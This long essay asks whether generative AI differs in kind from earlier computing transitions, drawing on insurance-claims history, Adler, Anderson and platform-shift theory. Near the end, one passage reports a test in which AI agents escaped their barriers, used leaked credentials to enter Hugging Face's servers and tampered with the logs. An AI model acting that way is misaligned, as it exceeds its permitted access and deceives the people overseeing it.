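# Is generative AI different in kind from earlier computing transitions?

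## Computing transitions from the mainframe to generative AI

Generative AI systems are trained on large amounts of data and produce text, code, images or actions on request. They reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Many people place generative AI in a series of computing transitions, meaning changes in where computing happens, who can use it and who sells it. There have been several since the 1950s, from the mainframe to the smartphone, and each enriched some companies and damaged others. Some argue that generative AI does not belong in this series because it has properties that none of the earlier technologies had.

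The two sides often argue about different things. Generative AI might be bigger than the earlier transitions, faster, different in how it works, or more dangerous, and evidence for one of these does little to support the others. Testing any of them requires a record of the earlier transitions for comparison. This section uses the handling of an insurance claim as its example throughout, because insurers were among the first businesses to buy computers and the steps are easy to follow: a customer reports a loss, and the insurer checks that a policy covers it, works out the amount and pays.

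### Mainframes

A mainframe is a large central computer that one organisation runs for all its departments. *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* (Yates, 1993) follows life insurers from the 1890s, when they adopted tabulators (electromechanical machines that sorted and counted punched cards), to 1954, when they got their first computers. In December 1954, Franklin Life installed a $1 million Univac computer in Springfield, Illinois. The company tore out windows and walls to get it in and hired a derrick to lift it five floors, according to The State Journal-Register's *Springfield History*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry* that about 300 insurance companies had a total of some 800 computers by 1963.

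Insurers used computers for other work before they used them for claims. Between 1948 and 1952, a Society of Actuaries committee looked for work that would keep a computer busy enough to pay for itself. Yates recounts that it rejected the calculation and payment of death claims because there were too few of them and the machines could not yet store the tables needed for the calculations. The committee chose premium billing instead. Most insurers also kept their punched cards for almost two more decades, because clerks could see the holes in a card but not the charges on magnetic tape.

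State Farm, an American car insurer, began processing claims by computer in 1962. Willke (1992), who led the team that built the system, describes it in *Electronic Marvels at State Farm Mutual*. A clerk with a new claim typed the state and policy number on a special typewriter connected to the regional office's computer. Within two seconds the typewriter printed a description of the car, the coverage in force and the policy's most recent lapse, if any. At about four in the afternoon the day's transactions went to the computer room, where one machine checked and sorted them and a second updated the policy records on magnetic tape. A program called Run 6A then matched claims to policies. It paid certain simple claims, which State Farm called Fast Track claims, and for the rest it produced forms for a claims representative to handle.

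According to Willke, no other insurer had a program that did this. An employee named Ken Reeser wrote it. Twelve people from State Farm and three from IBM wrote the whole set of programs, and the machines followed only the instructions they had written. The system went live in Iowa on 1 October 1962, but the programmers' mistakes, compounded by clerks' data-entry errors, kept it from producing acceptable work until 2:30 a.m. on 17 October.

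Few employees touched the computer itself. At Country Companies, another Illinois insurer, Sandra Harsher Haas was a keypunch operator in the claims department from 1968 to 1972. She typed data onto cards that then went to the computer room. The McLean County Museum of History's *Punch Cards and Computing* notes that the keypunch room was so loud that the company closed it off with glass. Richard Shellito, later a systems vice president at State Farm, was a claims representative there in the late 1960s, working with pencils and carbon paper, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Richard Shellito State Farm* (2006).

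In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of six mainframes that could all run the same programs. Until then, customers who bought a new computer had to scrap their old programs and start again, according to IBM's history of the machine. Ars Technica's *50 years ago IBM created mainframe that helped bring men to the Moon* (2014) cites prices from the original announcement of $133,000 to $5.5 million, or $2,700 to $115,000 a month to rent. IBM spent $5 billion developing the System/360, twice its 1962 revenue according to the Computer History Museum, and the machines gave it two decades of dominance. Remington Rand, which made the Univac, had already lost its early lead.

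Employment at American insurers rose by about 32% between 1954 and 1964, faster than in the rest of the non-farm economy. But insurers also sold far more policies in those years, so the figure doesn't show how many more clerks they would have hired without computers.

### The personal computer

Small computers were on sale in the 1970s, but the IBM Personal Computer, introduced in August 1981, brought them into ordinary companies. The basic model cost $1,565. It stood on a desk and ran programs on its own processor, so its owner could use it without going through a data-processing department.

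IBM bought the processor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. As a result, it lost control of the market when other manufacturers began to sell compatible machines. Microsoft and Intel became dominant, and by 1993 IBM was close to bankruptcy, according to *The Mainframe Paradox* in the newsletter 94040. In the years after IBM's launch, the machines spread through the offices of independent insurance agents, who later linked them into networks to share software and information, according to Insurance Journal's *A Brief History of Automation* (2000).

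The PC changed the estimating step of a claim. By the end of 1983 State Farm had tried out PC programs for estimating damage to cars and buildings, so a computer in the claims office did some of the arithmetic for deciding how much to pay. Programmers wrote the formulas in those programs, as they had written Run 6A. PCs also needed support staff. State Farm's office automation support group grew from a manager and six analysts in 1982 to more than eighty staff by 1990.

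### Client-server

A PC on its own had no access to the company's central records. Client-server computing provided that access by letting programs on desktop machines (the clients) request data and processing from a shared central machine (the server). Evans's 2021 essay *Mainframes, ML and digital transformation* places large companies' move from mainframes to client-server in the 1980s and 1990s. Any employee with a desktop machine and a login could now use company data directly. Software became a business of its own, and the gains went to firms such as Oracle, which sold databases, and SAP, whose programs ran a company's supply chain. Mainframe makers kept their existing customers but found few new ones.

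State Farm made this change in stages. Four programmers began work on an interactive claims system in 1978, and the next year the company chose Hewlett-Packard minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes and could each serve a single office. By the end of 1989, Willke reports, the system covered 872 of 934 offices and had 23,300 terminals and 3,450 PCs. The terminals ran no programs of their own, so the system was only partly client-server. It still changed the working day, because a claims representative could enter a claim and look it up again immediately. The 1962 system had answered questions about a policy within seconds, but new entries had waited for the processing run that began at about four in the afternoon. The number of people writing the rules also grew, and by the end of 1983 the claims programming division had 77 staff.

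Mainframes stayed in use alongside the newer machines. In 1990 State Farm's regional offices still processed policies on IBM mainframes, and more than 700 claims offices had dedicated lines to them, so a single claim could pass through a terminal, a minicomputer and a mainframe.

The total cost is harder to state than the price of a mainframe because it was spread over desktop machines, servers, software licences and staff. State Farm's accounts give some idea of how spending shifted towards labour. In 1973 the company spent $34.0 million on data-processing equipment and $14.8 million on the associated labour. By 1981 it spent $40.5 million on equipment and almost as much, $40.4 million, on labour.

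### The web

Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, made the World Wide Web public in 1991, and CERN gave up its rights to the software in 1993. A website runs largely on its owner's servers, and a browser displays the result on any connected computer, inside or outside the company. The software was free or nearly free, but users paid for a PC and a connection. From December 1996, America Online, then the largest American provider, charged $19.95 a month for unlimited access.

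94040 quotes an estimate by Evans that there were perhaps 100 million PCs in the world in 1995, three quarters of them in offices; the later figure is 1.5 billion. Google gained most from the web. Netscape, whose browser had made the web popular, lost to Microsoft. The web weakened Microsoft's control over which platform programmers wrote for, but a great many people bought Windows to get online.

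For the first time, policyholders used the insurer's computers themselves. They could report a dented car on a web form at home, doing the typing that had once been a keypunch operator's job. Connecting to a public network also exposed insurers to attack from outside. At State Farm, every employee had a workstation by 2006, and Shellito told PropertyCasualty360 that staff could now do complex tasks for themselves. He remembered when claims representatives could not even touch the copying machine. Programmers still specified the fields on the web form, the checks on what a customer typed and the route a claim took afterwards.

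### Software as a service, the cloud and the smartphone

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a customer rents and uses over the internet instead of installing it on its own machines. With cloud computing, the customer also rents the hardware, using processing and storage in a provider's data centre. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, started in 1999 and was one of the first large SaaS companies. Amazon opened its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in 2006 and rented out a small virtual server for ten cents an hour.

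With the cloud, a department could buy software without waiting for a place on the central IT schedule. All it needed was, in Evans's words, "a URL, a login and a corporate credit card". The larger customers of Okta, a company that manages logins, used 175 applications on average. Amazon gained most, while IT departments lost much of their control. Evans estimates that up to half of the software at big companies was bought outside the IT department. Companies still moved slowly. He cites a Goldman Sachs survey in which chief information officers at big companies said that less than a quarter of their workflows were in the cloud, about fifteen years after Amazon began selling cloud services.

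The smartphone arrived alongside cloud computing, with Apple selling the first iPhones in June 2007 at $499 for the cheaper model. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* treats cloud and mobile as one change, since the cloud made data and applications available from anywhere and the phone let people carry a screen everywhere. Part of an app runs on the phone and the rest in a data centre. Anyone with a smartphone and a signal could use these apps, including many people who had never owned a PC. Apple took most of the profits, and Google's Android system ran on most of the phones that Apple did not make. The losers were Microsoft, which had been selling a mobile version of Windows since 2000, and Nokia, which in 2007 was selling more than two and a half times as many phones as Samsung.

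Salesforce describes how a State Farm claim works with the software it sells. The customer files by phone, on the website or in the app. An agent sees the customer's data in one place, along with an automatically generated action plan that lists tasks in order of priority, and the customer may get a text message when the payment reaches the bank. Linking software fetches the data from State Farm's billing and claims systems, which remain the company's official records. In Salesforce's products, an action plan is a template in which an administrator lists the tasks and deadlines beforehand, and the software copies them into each new case.

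So people were still writing the rules sixty years after Ken Reeser. One partial exception is older than generative AI. Many insurers use statistical models to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Programmers choose the data and the method for these models, but the weight given to each warning sign is calculated from past claims.

### The survival of the mainframe

In 1991 the technology writer Stewart Alsop predicted that the last mainframe would go out of service on 15 March 1996, a prediction he later admitted was wrong. The installed capacity of IBM's mainframes, measured in millions of instructions per second, grew more than tenfold between 2000 and 2020, and 94040 attributes the growth largely to the technologies that had supposedly replaced them. For example, a bank customer who used to check a balance at a cash machine once a week now opens an app every day, and each check sends another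 transaction to the bank's mainframe.

IBM was still selling mainframes briskly in 2026. Its mainframe hardware revenue in the first quarter was 51% higher than a year earlier, after a rise of 67% in the quarter before. Growth this fast is typical of the first year or so of a new model, in this case the z17, and will fade. The capacity figure is better evidence of lasting use, but it mostly reflects existing customers expanding their systems and is weak evidence of whether anyone without a mainframe would choose one today.

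Programs can last nearly as long as the machines. State Farm moved its 1962 system onto System/360 computers, which ran it by emulating the older hardware. In August 1976, its managers were still planning what to do with the staff they would free by retiring the system. Every IBM mainframe since 1964 derives from the first System/360s, according to the Computer History Museum.

### Generative AI from 2019 to 2026

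Stratechery dates the end of the smartphone era to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT and most other current generative AI use a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. This is repeated across an enormous quantity of text. To write something, the software selects a fragment using the probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again.

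A model trained only in this way continues whatever text it receives. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its output, until it responds to requests. Such a model can summarize a driver's rambling account of a collision for the claim file. Systems that generate images or video are also neural networks trained on large collections of examples, though many produce their output by other methods.

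OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a passage in plausible prose for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. OpenAI withheld the full version until that November because it was concerned about misuse. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and users found that it could carry out many simple tasks when the request included a few examples. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, let people use a later model of the same family through an ordinary chat window. The model ran in cloud data centres, so users needed only a browser. The service was free, and OpenAI added a paid version at $20 a month in February 2023.

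A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers do this largely by rewarding correct results in further training. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, as a preview in September 2024. If asked whether an insurance policy covers a flooded basement, such a model may generate several pages working through the policy's definitions and exclusions before giving a short reply.

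An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It runs in a loop. The model outputs a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is complete or a person stops it. An agent working on a claim could open the policy record, write to the customer for a missing document and fill in the payment form, if the insurer had given it access to those systems. Agents for programming came into wide use during 2025, including Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released that February.

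By 2026 agents had reached companies' oldest computer systems. In February Anthropic said that Claude Code could help to modernise old systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many mainframe programs still use, and IBM's shares fell by about 13% in a day. Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, replied that translating the code is not enough to move such systems, because so much else depends on the underlying machine. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said that customers who used IBM's own AI coding assistant for mainframes were adding mainframe capacity three times as fast as those who did not. 94040 takes this as a sign that AI is increasing the use of mainframes, but it may equally be that companies already expanding their mainframes had the most reason to buy the assistant.

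## What would make a technology different in kind

Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property they share, and in kind when one has a property the other lacks. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler examined this distinction in 1966 lectures at the University of Chicago that became the book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). Adler wanted to know how humans differ from other animals, but the definitions apply to any two things, including two generations of computers.

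### Degree, threshold and radical difference

In an example from Adler's *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), two runways differ in degree if one is longer. A triangle and a circle differ in kind because only the triangle has angles. One such property is enough to establish a difference in kind, and finding more only makes the conclusion safer. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree in other respects, so a long list of similarities between a chatbot and a search engine would not prove that they are the same kind of thing.

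Adler called a difference in kind superficial if a difference in degree causes it. Water is the standard example. Cooling it from 20°C to 1°C changes little that anyone would notice, but a little below zero it becomes a solid that keeps its shape. The molecules are the same and have only slowed down. A radical difference in kind requires some factor in one thing's make-up that the other lacks entirely. Adler hesitated to give any example outside human beings, because he expected someone to find an underlying difference in degree.

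"Superficial" is an unlucky word, since the effects can be large. A lake that has frozen hard enough will carry a truck.

Some differences in kind are only apparent. In his 1966 lecture *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler compared them to a rainbow crossed by dark bands, whose colours look separate until the bands are removed. He read Darwin as explaining the gaps between species this way, with the intermediate varieties having gone extinct. Computing has gaps like this too. A claims clerk who retired in 1975 and first met a chatbot in 2023 would have seen two very different machines. The clerk would have missed the fraud-detection models in between, whose weights were already learned from past claims rather than set by a programmer.

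The step from the telegraph to the telephone is harder to classify than freezing. Both send an electrical signal along a wire at about the same speed. A telegraph customer handed a message to an operator who knew Morse code, while a telephone customer talked and heard someone answer. The telegraph could not carry a voice, so in that respect the two differ in kind. The underlying difference, though, is how finely the current varies. A Morse key switches it on and off, while a telephone makes it rise and fall with the sound. Alexander Graham Bell came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire at different pitches, and his 1876 patent is titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". The difference in kind therefore looks superficial in Adler's sense, even though telephones were a new instrument and went into millions of homes.

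The telephone also shows how easily a technology qualifies as different in kind. Almost any two technologies differ in kind in some respect. For example, the web let policyholders use an insurer's computers for the first time, and a smartphone has a camera. So calling generative AI different in kind means little without naming a property that the earlier transitions lacked and showing that something important depends on it.

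A radical difference between two computers is hard to imagine. A large language model runs as arithmetic on processors, and State Farm's 1962 computers could in principle have done the same calculations, given enough tape and an extremely long time. But a difference in kind could still appear at a threshold, as when gradual cooling turns water to ice.

In *Man and machine, part 2*, another of the Chicago lectures, Adler distinguished computers that only follow a programmer's instructions from machines that would learn from experience and could be taught a language. He thought the two differed in principle, though nobody had yet built a learning machine that could converse. His proposed test was Alan Turing's game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Adler argued that a machine's success would show the difference between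 people and animals to be superficial, because engineers would have built the machine from material parts and nobody could seriously claim that something immaterial had crept in. Chatbots that learned English from text now hold such conversations, so by Adler's own reasoning the difference between people and animals, his one candidate for a radical difference, is probably superficial too.

Adler thought such differences could still matter. In the closing lecture, *The difference it makes, part 1* (1966), he argued that law and morality distinguish persons from things, and that the ability to converse could mark that distinction even if it came only from having a bigger brain. If dolphins or robots could converse, he argued, people would owe them a kind of respect that they do not owe other animals or machines.

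### How more of something can become different

Adler's account does not explain how an increase in quantity produces a new property. The physicist Philip Anderson took up this question in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen keeps slipping through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed a still heavier one doing so at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms from a living organism never turns inside out. The same laws of quantum mechanics govern all these molecules, but as they get bigger, a fixed shape appears that ammonia does not have.

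Anderson concluded that scientists may be able to explain a large system by the laws that govern its parts and still be unable to predict from those laws what the system will do. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials) thirty years before they managed to explain it. This undercuts the common argument that a language model can never do more than its training to predict the next fragment of text suggests. It gives little support to the opposite view, though, because Anderson offers no reason to expect any particular ability to appear in a larger model.

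He was also cautious about carrying the idea outside physics, and said there might be no useful parallel with complex cultural and biological systems. Strictly speaking, the sharp transitions he described occur only in infinitely large systems, and smaller ones approach them gradually. Whether AI performance has such thresholds has to be measured. According to Psych Safety's *More Is Different*, the essay ends with Karl Marx on quantity turning into quality, and with an exchange in which Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money.

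### Bigger, faster, different in how it works, more dangerous

The four claims about AI are that it will affect more of the economy than earlier technologies did ("bigger"), that it is spreading or improving in less time ("faster"), that it works on a different principle, and that it can do worse harm. Past technologies show how one of these claims can be true without the others.

Neither technical novelty nor fast adoption reliably shows how much a technology will change people's lives or the economy. The shipping container was a steel box, and ships, cranes and lorries already existed when an American haulier first sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston in 1956. Ports took years to rebuild around containers, yet few inventions have done more for world trade. Threads, a social network much like Twitter that Meta opened in July 2023, had 100 million sign-ups in five days, far quicker than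 ChatGPT, but it changed hardly anyone's life.

The insurers' fraud models worked on a different principle from their other software, but they remained a specialist tool in one part of the business. As for danger, oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. The engines worked the same way as before and drivers noticed little, but the exhaust poisoned children for decades.

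Comparisons that seem to conflict may therefore all be sound. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025), an engineer at Ontario Tech University, argues that AI simultaneously resembles nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone in how it spreads and who profits from it. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can put civilisation at risk while ordinary life goes on for most people.

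Some of these claims are related. Rapid adoption can make a harmful product more dangerous, because the product may reach everyone before anybody notices the harm. But record sign-ups for a free chatbot are mainly evidence that it was free and easy to access, and anyone who cites them to predict catastrophe has to show separately that the chatbot is harmful.

### The argument from earlier false alarms

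The commonest reason for expecting AI to be ordinary is historical. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Earlier technologies, such as the steam engine and the mainframe, also looked unprecedented, and some people expected them to transform or wreck society.
2. Each time, society absorbed the change through new laws, habits and institutions, and the complete break did not come.
3. Generative AI looks unprecedented now for much the same reasons.
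4. So generative AI will probably turn out to be ordinary too.

This argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion likely but not certain. The historical part comes from Makrehchi, who lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that none was a true singularity, meaning a break so complete that familiar laws, trends and tools of government stop working. He calls them rapid but governable shifts.

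A technology could count as ordinary by this test and still be catastrophic for a great many people. The seven include the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492). Makrehchi writes that evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but most of the indigenous population of the Americas died during it.

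### The automation alarm of the 1960s

The alarm over automation in the early 1960s is a better test, because it concerned computers and produced forecasts definite enough to check. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The committee wrote that the computer and the self-regulating machine had begun a new era of production, which it called cybernation. It thought this era differed from the industrial era as much as industry had differed from agriculture, and was arriving far faster. It predicted that output would become almost unlimited and would need less and less human labour.

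The committee reported that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and the committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts. The committee predicted that if cybernation spread to services, as many expected, the private sector would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years. It concluded that the country would have to stop relying on jobs as the main way of distributing income.

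Congress responded that August by setting up a commission. Unemployment had already fallen to about 5.0% by then, and it was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Private employers added millions more jobs over the rest of the decade.

In a personal introduction to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, chairman Howard Bowen credited the fall in unemployment to the tax cuts and other budget measures that began in early 1964. He expected the war in Vietnam to lower it further. A mid-1960s essay in The New York Review of Books had similarly blamed unemployment on an economy growing too slowly to keep up with rising productivity and a growing workforce. This is strong evidence against the committee's explanation, because a tax cut would not have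 put millions of people back to work if machines had made them unemployable.

The committee was partly right. Bowen reported that productivity had grown by about 3% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years, which gives some support to the claim that change was getting faster. Some places also suffered badly. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and Bowen called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, a member of the commission, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM made and sold them.

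The episode supports the inductive argument, since intelligent people mistook a slump in demand for a new era and described it in language that could have been written today. But they also overestimated the machines. The memorandum repeats a remark by the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, that new machines had on average the skills of a high school graduate. Current language models can read a paragraph and answer questions about it, which no machine could do in 1964, so a forecast that failed then because of computers' limitations might come true later.

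### What the false alarms leave open

A longer run of false alarms makes a true one less likely but doesn't rule it out. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if someone knows nothing beforehand about how often an event happens and then sees it fail to happen *n* times in a row, the chance that it happens the next time is 1/(*n* + 2). For Makrehchi's seven upheavals that is 1/9, or about 11%, and getting it down to 1% would take 98 cases. The 11% is not a forecast for AI, because the rule assumes that every case has the same chance of being a break, and people disagree about whether that holds for AI and the printing press. But the calculation does show that seven cases are too few to make a break very improbable.

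The record is also biased. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave nobody to write about it, so no surviving history includes one. And some past alarms were correct. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution was right that, alongside cybernation, there was a second revolution in weapons that could obliterate civilisation.

The historian Adam Tooze makes a related complaint in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He points out that fascism lost and the nuclear arms race stayed under control, and he suspects that commentators choose such examples because the endings are reassuring. This is a fair warning about how people choose examples, but it is not evidence that the present case is new, and people who expect disaster choose their precedents selectively too.

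In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) proposes that AI would break the pattern of earlier transitions by covering the full range of human ability. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others for people to move into, but in theahura's view, AI that did everything better than people would leave none. In Adler's terms this is a threshold at the end of a continuous scale, because automating 60% or 90% of tasks differs only in degree. theahura thinks it is almost true by definition that no jobs would remain, but this goes too far. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because the lawyer's hours are scarce. People could keep some work for the same reason as long as computing power was scarce, though perhaps at very low wages.

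Makrehchi accepts the historical record but also thinks it does not cover rare extremes. He suggests watching whether simple trends still predict AI performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These are sensible things to watch, but except for the contrast between years and months, he gives little idea of how large a change would count as a difference in kind. They also test different claims, since a technology could overwhelm the courts because it was fast, even if it was otherwise unremarkable.

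### Judging a historical analogy

The answer depends largely on which past technology is the right comparison. In *AI is (not) the new* (2026), Google researchers Rida Qadri, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Remi Denton offer a method for comparing technologies. They object to analogies based on a general impression of importance, such as calling AI the new electricity or the new printing press, because nobody can tell which property is supposed to carry over. They instead ask which human activity each technology enters, what principle it organises that activity on, and what technical mechanism it uses.

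The activity matters because one invention can have different effects in different fields. In news, the telegraph cut the time between an event and the report of it. In commodity markets, it reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation. Technologies can also share a principle without sharing a mechanism. A library's card catalogue and a search engine are physically different, but both point the reader to a source. A language model works on another principle, since it composes an answer from patterns across its training text, and the reader may never see a source.

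Qadri and colleagues then distinguish consequences of the mechanism itself from those that depend on people's choices. Printing inevitably produced thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translators and the protection of local princes. Qadri and colleagues count the loss of a traceable source in language models as a consequence of the mechanism, and hold that adding citations afterwards does not undo it.

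The method works well on an insurance claim. State Farm's Run 6A applied written rules to a simple claim, whereas a language model given the same job would infer an answer. State Farm could, in principle, have shown a customer the rule that blocked a payment, but a language model has no such line of code. In both cases, the insurer decides whether an employee must approve the payment. The method also applies to Evans's series of platform shifts, which concerns where software runs and who profits from it. Generative AI could fit that series and still produce its answers on a new principle.

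The three authors probably overstate their case on citations. If a chatbot quotes the exclusion for flood damage and links to the page of the policy, the customer can read that page, however the chatbot produced the sentence around the quotation. The authors concede that the line between mechanism and choice is open to dispute, and that the opacity of these systems may be partly due to companies' decisions not to publish training data or invest in ways of inspecting the models. Their method is most useful for assessing the claim that AI works differently, and helps little with judging how fast AI will spread or how much harm it could do.

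### Who gains from calling AI a new kind of thing

Some critics think the whole vocabulary is a sales pitch. The linguist Emily Bender traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start, meant to attract money and distance the work from a rival field called cybernetics. She says it still helps sell products by lumping together programs that play chess, predict protein shapes and generate text, as if they were all one technology.

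In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that utopians and pessimists alike tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) adds a recent example, President Trump's proposal at the United Nations in September 2026 that advanced AI be called "super intelligence". Sinha also dislikes the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because the model performs the same operation when it is right. Sinha thinks such metaphors lead lawmakers to regulate an imaginary mind.

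In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, Messer (2026) accuses everyone who predicts the end of humanity of selling something, but he could be accused of the same for promising "the most magical age in human history". A company may gain from calling its product a new form of intelligence when it talks to investors and an ordinary tool when it talks to regulators. Such interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, as Watson seems to have recognised at IBM, but they do not make it false.

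More accurate wording would not remove the danger either. Sinha complains that reporters wrote of "rogue agency" after a test of AI agents, and the phrase may well be misleading. But in that test the agents got past the barriers around them, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face and tampered with the logs.

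## The case that generative AI is another platform shift

A platform is the layer that programmers write software for, such as Windows on the PC. A platform shift happens when programmers start writing most new software for a different platform, which usually changes who dominates the industry. People who group generative AI with the PC and the smartphone mostly mean that it is such a shift. They can still expect its effects to be enormous.

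### How a platform shift works

In his twice-yearly slide presentation *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) describes what usually happens in a platform shift. Investment, invention and new companies all move to the new layer. The market grows, and new gatekeepers control access to it. Businesses outside the technology industry have to work out whether the new technology is a useful tool, a new source of revenue or a threat to their existence.

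In the 1990s, programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. It made Windows very hard to compete with on PCs but was of little help to Microsoft on smartphones, which couldn't run those programs.

Smartphones first outsold PCs in the last quarter of 2010. Instagram launched that October as an iPhone app, came to Google's Android in April 2012 and reached Windows phones only in November 2013. By then manufacturers were selling about a billion smartphones and 315 million PCs a year. Windows ran on roughly 90% of the PCs and 3% of the phones, or about a quarter of the total. Microsoft still dominated PCs, but they were now the smaller part of a larger market. Apple and Google now set the rules for selling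 apps and took a commission of up to 30%.

Smartphones ended Microsoft's position as the company that most new consumer software had to go through. Evans (2026), in *AI eats the world*, says they made Microsoft irrelevant, but that goes too far, since Windows and Office stayed very profitable and Microsoft is now one of the biggest investors in AI.

### Why dominant companies lose ground

Microsoft saw phones coming and was already selling phone software when the iPhone appeared. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried to explain failures like Microsoft's in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). His main example was the disk drive. In the late 1970s the leading firms sold 14-inch drives to mainframe makers, who wanted 300 to 400 megabytes of storage. New firms brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers had no use for these, and two thirds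 of the established firms never made one. But minicomputer makers wanted a smaller drive, and their orders paid for improvements until 8-inch drives were good enough for mainframes too. Every maker of 14-inch drives was eventually driven out.

Christensen called an innovation disruptive if it starts out worse by the standards of existing customers and then improves until it takes them. A sustaining innovation gives those customers a better version of something they already buy. (Most people now use "disruptive" more loosely, for anything that causes large losses to existing firms or jobs.)

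Disruption theory is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. In 2007 Christensen said it implied that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone, which looked like a sustaining improvement on phones that Nokia already sold. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, used it in early 2023 to warn that chatbots might disrupt Google's search engine. By 2025 he thought Google was doing much better than he had expected.

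In "Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry" (1999), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein describe a platform as a set of standards in which buyers and sellers have both invested. A company with thousands of mainframe programs and a trained staff will not switch to a slightly better machine, so direct challenges to an established platform usually fail. Successful challengers started with people whom the old platform served badly. Minicomputers first served scientists and engineers, PCs first served hobbyists, and both moved into business computing once they had improved.

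Bresnahan and Greenstein also noticed that several firms could each control an essential part of one platform, an arrangement they called divided technical leadership. IBM, Microsoft and Intel all supplied parts of the PC, and each had reason to try to take the others' profits, a contest that IBM lost.

Generative AI fits this account quite well. People first used chatbots for help with essays, emails and bits of code, for which few employers had a dedicated system. Companies connected chatbots to their main systems later. Technical leadership is divided too. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run much of the data-centre capacity, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models that other firms build products on.

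### Evans, Thompson and Nadella

Evans argues that a new platform reshapes technology every 10 to 15 years, and that generative AI is the latest, after mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. That interval is only approximate, since the gaps between the System/360, the IBM PC, the public web, the iPhone and ChatGPT are 17, 10, 16 and 15 years. Evans also leaves out client-server and the cloud, and adding them would make the intervals shorter and less regular.

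Evans's better point is that earlier changes also looked new at the time. On one slide in the May 2026 presentation, he tells 25-year-olds that every item on the list was very exciting and looked totally different from what came before. If people felt that way about the web and the smartphone, feeling it about AI is weak evidence of a break. Evans also thinks the people who call each boom different are generally right, but that it can still be a bubble. He used the title *AI eats the world* for four editions in a row. His *Presentations* page lists a November 2026 successor, given at the Slush conference in Helsinki, with the more cautious title *AI Questions*.

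Thompson focuses more on who loses, and suggests assuming that the winners of one era will be handicapped in the next because of their success. Microsoft held Office back from the iPhone and iPad to protect Windows, and Nokia built a new operating system instead of putting Android on its phones. Google and Samsung willingly copied Apple and did well.

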